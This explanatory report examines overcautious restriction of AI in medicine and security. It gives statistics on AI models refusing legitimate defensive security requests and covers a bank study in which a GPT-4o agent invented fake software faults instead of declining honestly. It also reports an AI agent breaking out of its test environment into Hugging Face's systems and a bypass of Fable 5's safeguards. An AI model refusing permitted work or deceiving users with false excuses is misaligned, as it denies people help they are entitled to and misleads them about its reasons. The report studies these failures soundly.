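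*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved the result when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make it worse when the AI was more accurate.

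In medicine, AI is increasingly more accurate than physicians. Berz cites a 2025 result from Microsoft, whose diagnostic system was right on up to 85% of a set of case studies, while experienced physicians were less than a quarter as accurate. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes the company's later study, published in *Science* in October 2026. This time the physicians had reference materials, and they were right on 36% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 83% for the system. A doctor who would get most of these cases wrong alone is unlikely to know which of the system's answers to overturn, though these figures don't show how well physicians would review those answers.

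Reviewers can also fail by agreeing too easily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that his group also found that AI mistakes led radiologists to misread scans they had read correctly without it. A doctor who approves nearly everything gives patients little protection, though the hospital can still share the blame with that doctor.

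Hospitals can benefit from AI without removing doctors from the process. Doctors may know things that the AI doesn't, such as a symptom that nobody entered in the record. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, and the benefit came from giving a second reading only to the scans that most needed it. A cautious clinic that bought the same AI but kept two readers for every scan would lose most of the saving in work, and would be using a configuration that the trial didn't test.

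Whether mandatory review is overcautious therefore depends on the task. A hospital can find out by comparing the accuracy of the AI alone, the doctor alone and the two together, but the comparison may not settle the matter if the hospital's main concern is blame. Researchers from Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas warn that society may expect doctors to know exactly when to trust AI and when to override it, which they fear will lead to burnout and more errors (McCombs School of Business, *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?*, 2025). Dai and Singh note that when AI makes the final medical decision, responsibility falls on its developer, which gives developers a reason to keep a doctor in charge even where the AI does better alone.

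## AI systems restricted too tightly to do their job

An organisation can adopt an AI system and still lose much of its value to over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. Security teams are especially affected because they handle the same malicious code and use the same vocabulary as the attackers they defend against. In one study, AI models from 2024 refused about one in eight requests from students defending computer networks. In another, a bank's customer service agent invented technical faults when its rules left it no honest way to decline. Newer models still block some legitimate security work, although developers now give vetted defenders less restricted versions.

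### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of American students protect live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from these students and the responses of three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The students had permission for this work, so the study counts every refusal as a mistake.

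| Kind of request | Share refused |
| --- | --- |
| All requests | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With security terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such terms | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without such a claim | 11.6% |

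Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Students who said they were authorised got more refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may treat this claim as a sign of deception because attackers often make it too.

The refusal labels are rough because a program applied them to any response containing certain phrases, including warnings that something was potentially malicious. A useful answer about malware could contain such a warning, so the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis may be too high.

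Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The program had labelled 50% of them as refusals, and the researchers agreed on only 35%. The paper concludes that its refusal rates are upper limits, but this doesn't follow. The program flagged only 12.2% of all responses, so a sample in which it flagged half can't have been typical. Program and researchers gave the same label to 80% of the sample, which means that about 65 of the 100 flagged responses were real refusals, and so were about 5 of the 100 unflagged ones. If those proportions hold for the whole dataset, the true refusal rate is

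0.122 × 65% + 0.878 × 5% ≈ 12.3%.

The overall figure could therefore be about right even though a third of the flagged responses were not refusals. The differences between kinds of request are less reliable because the program probably makes more mistakes on some topics than on others.

These comparisons are also uncontrolled. The paper calls the requests with and without security terms "semantically equivalent", but they were different requests that students happened to make, and a student who mentions an exploit may also be asking for something riskier. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained a listed term, and that about 255 of the 291 refusals involved none of them, so the terms can't explain most of the refusals. Only about ten requests combined a security term with a claim of authorisation, so the 50% refusal rate for this combination, the highest in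 the paper, comes from about five refusals.

To test whether the claim of authorisation itself caused refusals, the researchers used a model to reword requests without it. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a difference of about a dozen requests. However, the paper's description suggests that they reworded only requests that had been refused, in which case the rate could hardly have risen. Models can respond differently to the same request, so some of these refusals might have disappeared if the researchers had resent the original requests.

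Nobody measured how much the refusals weakened security. The paper's methods include correlating each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but it reports no result. A student whose request was refused could ask again or do the task by hand, and the consequences could have ranged from a few seconds' delay to losing control of a server.

An AI agent working alone may not recover so easily. If a task takes *n* requests in a row, and each has a probability *f* of being wrongly refused, the agent finishes with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. It would complete 82% of 20-step tasks at a refusal rate of 1%, and 7% at the students' rate of 12.2%. This assumes that refusals are independent and that the agent gives up at the first one.

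### What newer models block

Developers have since relied more on classifiers, separate programs that check requests for signs of danger. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers passed requests on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. It expected them to catch some harmless requests, but reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

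As The Hacker News (2026) points out, this figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower. But the figure is an average over all users, and the rate for security teams could be much higher. If one session in 25 involved security work, the classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and still trigger in only 4% of the total. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK reported that ordinary defensive terms frequently triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, significantly more often than Anthropic's figure suggested.

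Fable 5 itself seems to have been less of a problem than its classifiers. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal in safety tests using prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update to the classifiers cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. If the new version stops dangerous requests as well as the old one did, most of the earlier switches were unnecessary. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5.1, released in September, had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The company still chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity than it had for Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 was more capable in that area, and said it would continue to block some harmless uses.

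OpenAI's Astra model also refuses more than its predecessor. In one test of inappropriate cybersecurity requests, it refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Fortune, 2026). A model that refused everything would score 100% on this test, so the higher score doesn't show how often Astra refuses defenders. None of these figures is directly comparable with the students' 12.2%.

### A block during a real attack

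In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The team first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Hugging Face didn't name these models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

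The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers. With AI, the team finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the blocks delayed the team or whether they led to further damage. A smaller company without suitable hardware or staff might have lost the whole benefit of using AI.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026) that security teams can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, so he is partly arguing for its own product. The company's incident report is more measured and states that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

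The origin of the attack is a reason for caution. According to the security training organisation SANS, it came from OpenAI models that the company was testing with reduced refusals, inside an environment meant to contain them. The reduced refusals contributed to the break-in, and the response to it was slower because another company's models had stronger restrictions.

### Access for verified defenders

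OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relies on checks of identity and employer, which are harder to get around than a typed claim of authorisation. When it introduced the programme, OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards it was still adjusting might affect security professionals. According to OpenAI, by the time of GPT-5.5, vetted defenders met fewer classifier refusals when they analysed malware, looked for vulnerabilities or tested patches. The safeguards still blocked credential theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems.

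Anthropic gives selected defenders Claude Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable with some safeguards lifted. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Removing the outer safeguards does not always make much difference. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how three versions of GPT-5.6 handled requests for advanced security work, such as combining several exploits into one attack. The ordinary version, Sol, responded to 1.5% of the requests. The version of Sol that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, without system-level cyber guardrails, responded to 2%. A specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95%. Nearly all of Sol's refusals on this test must therefore come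 from the model's own training. Many of the requests were for help that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so Sol may still be useful for routine defence.

Vetting also takes time, so a company that first applies during a break-in may get access too late. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready beforehand.

### A bank's agent that invented faults

Researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan found that an AI agent under conflicting rules may give a false reason for not helping instead of openly refusing. In an early test, a user threatened to disconnect a GPT-4o banking agent unless it handed over billing information. The agent replied three times with what looked like a software error, then returned to normal when the user offered to verify their identity. The error messages were probably invented, since each contained a memory address with the letter "w", which doesn't occur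 in the hexadecimal numbers used for real addresses.

Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, then studied this behaviour in controlled conditions. They gave GPT-4o the role of a bank employee who had to help customers with their bills, but a fixed chart of permitted steps stopped it from opening the billing records. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers added instructions in stages, and each stage removed or discouraged another way of responding:

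| Instructions added | Turns | Invented faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None at first, then a threat of replacement, permission to give "plausible explanations", and hints | 360 | None |
| Warnings against disclosing data | 60 | None counted |
| No account data, and no stepping out of the role | 240, in four long sessions | 14 turns, in three of the four sessions |
| No appeal to bank policy, no retracting earlier statements, and examples of excuses | 240, in four long sessions | 71 turns, in three of the four sessions |

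In the 360 turns where the agent still had honest options, it invented no faults. Once the researchers had removed those options, it invented faults in six of the eight long sessions. In a separate run without account data, it blamed a slow hand-off to a billing module, although its instructions mentioned neither. The behaviour seemed harder to stop the longer it continued. When the researchers supplied the correct balance early in one session, the agent used it, but after several turns of excuses it ignored the figure. They ran only six of these trials, each under different conditions.

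The paper calls the excuses "spontaneous", which is too strong. Each stage kept the earlier instructions, so in every session with invented faults, the agent already had permission to offer plausible explanations, along with hints about how to do so. By the last stage, it also had examples. Still, the permission and hints alone did not lead the agent to invent faults while other responses were available, and it made up many of the details itself.

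The counts are also inconsistent. The table shows no invented faults at one stage, but the text describes the agent citing nonexistent "audit restrictions" at that stage. The paper also reports that invented faults were 3.8 times as common in the final stage as in the stage with no account data, but it excludes a session with no invented faults from one average and includes such a session in the other. Treating both stages the same way gives a ratio of about five.

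Eight sessions with one model from 2024 can't show how common this is in real banks. All eight ran to 60 turns, longer than most customers would persist, yet two produced no invented faults and another produced only one. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that standard business guardrails create similar conflicts whenever a database fails. This is plausible, but they did not test it on a live service.

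If it does happen, the bank may not find out. A customer who is told that the billing system is down will probably try again later or complain about the outage, so the bank's records would show a technical problem when the actual cause was rules that were impossible to follow.

### A truthful way to decline

The remedy is to always give a system a truthful way to decline. The bank's agent could say that it can't show the balance in this chat and transfer the customer to an employee. In an experiment that supports this, Rodríguez and colleagues gave the agent five roles, and with no account data it invented faults in four of them. The exception was the compliance officer, whose formal manner let it say that it was not authorised to comment.

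In the 360 turns without invented faults, the agent disclosed data from its instructions or the conversation 62 times. A bank has good reason to prevent such disclosures, but it can do so without forbidding the agent to admit that it can't help.

An agent can refuse a request truthfully without revealing every rule. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that detailed explanations could help an attacker work out how the restrictions operate. They suggest, but have not tested, using software to check before each reply whether the agent can obey all its rules at once, and to pass the conversation to a person if it can't.

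Anthropic limited Fable 5's effectiveness for people developing advanced language models, according to the model's system card, quoted by Willison (2026). The safeguards were invisible to these users, who could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could produce. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so they have to block more harmless requests than invisible ones. Making a restriction visible can therefore increase over-refusal, at least for a time, but it also lets users know when to turn to another tool.

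### Missed harms and false positives

A guardrail typically estimates how dangerous a request is and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The balance between the two depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a guardrail catches 90% of these but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It will stop 90 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so more than 98% of its blocks are mistakes. In general, if a share *π* of requests is harmful, the guardrail catches a share *r* of them and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the others, it does more good than harm if

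*πrM* > (1 − *π*)*fC*,

where *M* is the average harm prevented by a correct block and *C* is the average harm caused by a wrongful one. With these numbers, *M* has to be at least 55 times as large as *C*. That may be easy to satisfy if the guardrail prevents attacks on hospitals, but not if it prevents rude replies from a shop's chatbot. A constant stream of false positives can also teach people to ignore a system, as happened with drug warnings.

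*M* should include only harm that the attacker could not have caused with another tool. Forlini reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made a version of this argument after the Hugging Face attack, saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do easily. The argument is weaker when the restricted model is much more capable than the alternatives.

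Researchers often summarise both kinds of error in an F1 score. It combines recall (*R*), the share of harmful items that a guardrail catches, with precision (*P*), the share of its blocks that are correct:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A guardrail with 88% precision and 88% recall has an F1 score of 88%. It misses 12% of harmful items, and 12% of the items it blocks are harmless.

Guardrails tend to do worse on material unlike their training data. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained the same kind of guardrail on three public datasets and tested each version on all three:

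| Training data | F1 on AEGIS2.0 | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.7% |

On every test, the version trained on matching data did best, by 6 to 15 percentage points. A hospital's messages may differ from public datasets more than these datasets differ from each other, so a supplier's published score is a poor guide to how a guardrail will perform there.

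*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight fields and found that they were often too lax, missing harmful content rather than blocking harmless content. In cybersecurity, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 1.8% of harmful examples. Two of the most sensitive guardrails, MDJudge 2 and one based on GPT-4o, each caught about 90%. Their F1 scores imply that 12% of what MDJudge 2 flagged was harmless, compared with 22% for the GPT-4o-based one. The choice of guardrail can therefore matter as much as the threshold. The harmless examples were designed to resemble harmful ones, so both guardrails would probably make fewer mistakes on everyday requests.

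### Why no guardrail can be perfect for every policy

Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error, but for some policies it can't eliminate them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves this. In its model, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is a program that gives a verdict on every output. A perfect guard blocks everything forbidden and nothing else. For an AI system that can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it.

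A perfect guard would be an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have one. Any guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and make it perfect. If such a guard never lets a forbidden text through, it blocks infinitely many harmless texts.

A guard can always check whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no guard can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever delete a user's files. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete the files only if the calculation finishes. The guard would then have to determine whether the calculation will ever finish, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

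Amer and colleagues note that real systems limit the length of their answers, and that for any fixed limit a perfect guard exists in principle, although there is no general method for constructing it. Their proof also sets no minimum for how often a guard makes mistakes in ordinary use. It shows that no supplier can guarantee perfect enforcement of every policy, but it is not evidence that a particular guardrail works badly.

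Controlling what a system does can be easier than judging what it writes. A monitor that sees every action and can stop any of them can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. The J.P. Morgan experiment used this kind of control to keep the agent out of the billing records. The control did nothing to prevent false explanations, because those were text and not forbidden actions.

Amer and colleagues also argue that blocking more is not automatically safer, since a blocked text may contain a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. They recommend that anyone proposing a restriction estimate the harm from what it blocks as well as from what it lets through.

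### Filters added after testing

An organisation that adds a filter after a trial, as the hospital group might do with its night-time assistant, is using an untested configuration. It can't simply adjust the trial results for the share of answers that the filter blocks. Suppose that 10% of conversations concern urgent problems with medicines, and that these account for half of the benefit measured in the trial. A filter that blocks only those conversations would remove half of the benefit. It might still be worthwhile if most of the assistant's dangerous errors also occur in those conversations. The organisation can't tell from the original trial unless the results for those conversations were reported separately, and even then patients might respond to a blocked answer in ways that didn't occur in the trial.

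Independent testers encountered a version of this problem when Fable 5's safeguards blocked some of their questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but significantly lower when testers scored them as failures. On one index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the two models combined scored 64.9, only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 alone.

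These scores are for different systems, and a buyer needs to know which one it will be using. If a security team's requests often trigger the safeguards, Opus 4.8 would do much of the work, even if the team had chosen Fable 5 for its test results. Similarly, tests of a filtered system don't show an organisation how the system will behave once the filter is removed.

### Reasons for the restrictions

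Neither Campbell and colleagues nor Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether liability caused the restrictions they studied. The students met refusals from models that developers had trained to avoid misuse. The J.P. Morgan researchers wrote the bank agent's conflicting rules themselves to see what would happen.

Developers give other reasons for their restrictions. Anthropic says people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage in areas such as cybersecurity. This might be its only reason, though a company that feared lawsuits would probably say the same.

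Government pressure is better documented than fear of lawsuits. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when the models returned in July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A developer whose best product has just been taken off the market has a strong incentive to accept more false positives, even if nobody is likely to sue. The government is also much more likely to hear about a failed safeguard than about a security team that wrongly lost access during an attack.

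## How defensive use of AI could be measured

Researchers could study defensive use of AI with the methods they have used to study defensive medicine. Surveys can suggest whether fear of blame influences decisions about AI, and natural experiments can show whether those decisions change when liability changes. Neither method can distinguish a harmful restriction from a useful one. That requires running the restricted system and a less restricted one on the same cases and comparing the harm that results from each.

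### Scenarios instead of direct questions

Asking managers whether they restrict AI for legal reasons is a poor way to measure defensive use. They may say yes because they want protection from lawsuits, or no because they find the motive embarrassing. A better survey would use scenarios like OTA's, which hid the purpose of the study and offered malpractice as one of several reasons.

A scenario for hospital managers could describe the night-time advice line and the assistant's error rate in a trial. Managers would choose between deploying the assistant as tested, deploying it with a filter, and keeping the recorded message. They would then pick their main reason from a list that could include accuracy, cost, workload, patients' trust and legal exposure.

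The researcher could also tell a randomly chosen half of the managers that the supplier will pay any damages, and the other half that the hospital will. If the first group restricts the assistant less, liability probably matters, even if nobody picks "legal exposure" as a reason. However, a supplier that offers to pay may also seem more confident in its product, so both versions of the scenario should give the same error rate for the assistant.

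Cuéllar and colleagues used a similar design, showing managers different proposed regulations. Their earlier working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, reports that general AI regulation reduced intended adoption more than rules for a particular industry or agency did. Managers in such studies risk nothing by their answers, and a real decision would also pass through lawyers and committees.

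### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit to an awkward motive without revealing it individually. In this invented example, 1,000 managers each read a list of statements and report only how many are true. Half of them, chosen at random, see three harmless statements:

- My organisation changed an IT supplier in the past year.
- My organisation uses AI to translate documents.
- I took a course on data protection this year.

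The other half also see a fourth statement: "I have supported a restriction on AI mainly to avoid blame, although I thought it would do more harm than good." If the first group accepts an average of 1.40 statements and the second group 1.62, an estimated 22% of managers have done this. The researcher can't tell which ones, except that a manager who answers 4 must have accepted the fourth statement. The three harmless statements should therefore be chosen so that few managers would accept all of them.

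*Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the method to language models, states the two assumptions behind it: that the extra statement does not change how people respond to the others, and that people report their totals truthfully.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used list experiments to ask workers on the research platform Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Each worker saw two lists, only one of which included the sensitive statement. The two resulting estimates averaged 14.2% (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 18.7%), compared with 11.3% in a separate group who were asked directly. The difference was not statistically significant, so anonymity may have had little effect.

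List experiments also need many respondents. Sehgal and colleagues gave the lists to 1,996 people and asked 504 the direct question, but the lists produced a less precise estimate. The lists would have needed roughly ten times as many people as the direct question to be equally precise. In the invented example, the true figure could plausibly be between about 11 and 33%. Thousands of managers who make decisions about AI would be much harder to recruit than thousands of online workers.

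Both of the Prolific figures may be far too low. Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users and found that 68.4% had used it on at least one study. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, so if they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the whole sample should have reported such use. Even in an anonymous survey, people don't report use that they have forgotten or don't think counts, such as looking up one answer.

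The 68.4% could also be too high. These users had completed about 1,750 studies each on average, and a program classified each study as involving AI or not. If it wrongly flagged one study in 2,000, a user with 1,750 studies would more likely than not have at least one wrongly flagged.

A list experiment on AI restrictions would similarly count only managers who know and remember that they acted from fear. It would also not show how many decisions they made from fear, just as the Pennsylvania survey counted doctors rather than tests.

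### Laws that affect only some organisations

If one state passes a law that raises liability for AI, researchers can use difference-in-differences, as they did with damage caps. A law with a size threshold allows another comparison, called regression discontinuity. For example, if a law applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, firms with 48 and 52 employees should be similar except that only the larger ones are covered. This method fails if firms avoid hiring a fiftieth employee or if other laws start at the same size. It also provides little evidence about how the law affects a company with 5,000 employees.

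Studies built around a law's start date are difficult to plan because legislators keep moving the dates. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes how the state postponed it to 30 June and then replaced it with a narrower one. According to the National Law Review, the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A study of what changed in Colorado in February 2026 would have examined a law that never came into force, although some firms had probably prepared for it.

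The European Union (EU) has also been changing its rules. As of March 2026, most of the remaining provisions of its AI Act were due to apply on 2 August, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). *MARLA* (2026) cites a regulation of 8 July that amended the Act to simplify its implementation. The Act applies to foreign organisations whose AI affects people in the EU, so American firms with European customers would make a poor comparison group.

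Colorado's new law requires employers that use AI for major employment decisions to keep relevant records for at least three years, according to Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*. These records might make the law more useful to researchers. But only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so a study would measure fear of a regulator more than fear of lawsuits. An employer that gave up AI to avoid the law might also have no records to keep. Researchers would have to choose comparison states carefully because several other places also have disclosure rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026).

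A California law comes closer to changing liability alone. *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* (Hancock, 2026) describes the law, which stops defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. However, a national company might respond by restricting its AI in every state, and a comparison between states would then wrongly suggest that the law had no effect.

A law can also be too weak to provide a test of defensive non-use. Since July 2023, New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have ignored the law, stopped using such tools, or decided that theirs weren't covered, which the law largely lets them judge for themselves. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law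 signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. Employers may therefore have had little reason to fear the law.

### What happened when states regulated AI in campaigns

At least one study already uses AI laws in this way, though it concerns election campaigns. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined the websites, emails and social media posts of US candidates from 2023 to 2025, using detection software to estimate how much of each campaign's content came from AI. Many states had passed laws that banned deceptive AI content in elections or required a label on it.

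Candidates under a ban used about 15% more AI than candidates under no law in a model that did not fully remove permanent differences between states. The overall difference was close to zero when Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates before and after their own state's law, relative to other states. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI under these laws, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. They tested federal, state and municipal races separately, so one such result could be due to chance.

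The laws mainly covered deceptive content, but the study measured AI content of all kinds, so a large drop would have suggested that campaigns were giving up lawful uses to be safe. The lack of such a drop is only weak evidence that they were not, since no case had yet clarified what the laws covered. Detection was also imperfect. Of 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, 48% had no detected AI content, although most of these tools were for outreach or logistics and might not have produced any.

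### Insurance renewals

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from business policies, and a new exclusion usually takes effect when a firm renews its policy. In January 2026, an organisation that writes standard policy wording introduced an exclusion for generative AI, according to Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* The broadest version removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers were asking state regulators to approve such exclusions, but that nobody would know how widely insurers applied them until renewals came in.

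Insurers might exclude AI mainly for the riskiest firms, so comparing firms with and without an exclusion would be misleading. Comparing firms by renewal date avoids this problem if firms set their dates before anyone had thought of AI exclusions. A researcher could compare firms that renew in January with similar firms that renew in July, during the months when only the first group has new policies.

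*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) used a similar method to study hiring. The 5,414 firms in the study already stored code on GitHub, and their contract review dates were set before GitHub launched its AI assistant, Copilot, for businesses. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. The reviews had no effect on technical hiring before the launch, or on the hiring of workers such as accountants after it, which suggests that the review dates affected hiring only through Copilot adoption.

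For insurance, suppose that January renewals make an extra 20% of firms aware of an AI exclusion, and that the share of firms restricting AI rises by 3 percentage points relative to the July group. The estimated effect on firms that learn of an exclusion is then

3 ÷ 0.20 = 15 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that renewal affects AI use only through the exclusion. Fenwick mentions that insurers may also change their application questions, and a question about AI could prompt a firm to review its systems even if its cover stays the same. Studying firms whose insurers asked about AI but added no exclusion would help separate the two effects.

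A bigger problem is that managers may not know their insurance excludes AI, and an exclusion they don't know about can't deter them from using it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that most clients of insurance brokers haven't checked their cover. Insurers may also narrow cover by changing a definition, which a firm might discover only when it makes a claim. Researchers would therefore have to ask managers what they believe their policy covers, as well as read the policy.

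### Changing models and missing records

AI systems change much faster than medical practice. If a company's assistant refuses half as many requests in March as in February, its managers may have become less cautious, or the supplier may have updated the model. A difference-in-differences analysis removes the effect of an update only if the update affects both compared groups equally. Researchers could ask each system the same questions every month and record its version, which would show when its behaviour changed but not why.

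Organisations also choose their own settings. A hospital with sicker patients may use a stricter filter and still have more injuries, which would make the filter look harmful. Randomly assigning some requests to each configuration avoids this, but the organisation has to agree to it.

Few outsiders can find out which settings an organisation uses. Even New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A list of tools would also omit the ones that agencies turned down. Company filings contain more about concerns than about settings. *Data as liability* analyses about 84,000 annual filings by US companies and finds that AI adoption is associated with about 5% more attention to the risk of data breaches. However, a company can discuss a risk at length without restricting anything.

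Researchers can test public chatbots without access to company records, but to measure the effect of a court ruling they need to start before it. No study appears to have used the Air Canada ruling as a natural experiment, and it is too late to test chatbots as they were in January 2024, the month before. Testing a few hundred company chatbots every month would give researchers a baseline for the next ruling.

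### Two configurations on the same cases

An organisation can test whether its own restrictions are overcautious by taking a random sample of past requests, including ones its system refused, and running each configuration on all of them. Each configuration should answer every request several times, since a model's answers vary. Experts who don't know which configuration produced an answer then score the harm that answer could cause.

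The experts should score harm from wrong answers separately from harm from missing ones. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions. Gringras found that models rank differently on the two kinds of harm. In IatroBench, GPT-5.2 scored lowest for harm from what it said (0.09, compared with 0.61 for Mistral's model), but a hospital that chose a model on this score alone could get one that leaves out too much.

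The comparison should include using no AI, because *First, do NOHARM* points out that keeping the status quo can also cause harm. The table gives invented results for 1,000 messages to the night-time advice line. Total harm is *wE* + *M*, where *E* is the number of harmful wrong answers, *M* is the number of harmful missing answers, and *w* is how many times worse a harmful wrong answer is than a harmful missing one.

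| Configuration | *E* | *M* | Total if *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 10 | *w* = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 12 | 3 | **9** | 15 | 39 | 123 | 243 |
| Narrow filter | 5 | 8 | 10.5 | **13** | **23** | 58 | 108 |
| Broad filter | 2 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 36 | **50** | 70 |
| Recorded message only | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | **60** |

The narrow filter is best when *w* is between about 0.7 and 7.3, and the broad filter is best from there up to 15. Above 15, the recorded message is the safest choice. If the hospital group compared only the broad filter with no filter, it would choose the broad filter whenever *w* was above 2.7 and would miss a better option for most values of *w*.

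Fear of blame has the same effect as a larger *w*. Suppose both kinds of harm are equally serious, but the officer expects blame for every harmful wrong answer and for only one in ten harmful missing answers. The officer will then choose as if *w* were 10 and install the broad filter. If the officer expects blame for only one in twenty harmful missing answers, they will keep the recorded message.

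This suggests a way to look for defensiveness. A hospital that chooses the broad filter after seeing these results is acting as if *w* were at least 7.3. If its clinicians put *w* at about 1, something other than patients' health is probably influencing the choice. That could be fear of blame, but it could also be distrust of the test. The clinicians should settle on *w* before anyone sees the results, because afterwards people can pick a value that justifies the configuration they already wanted.

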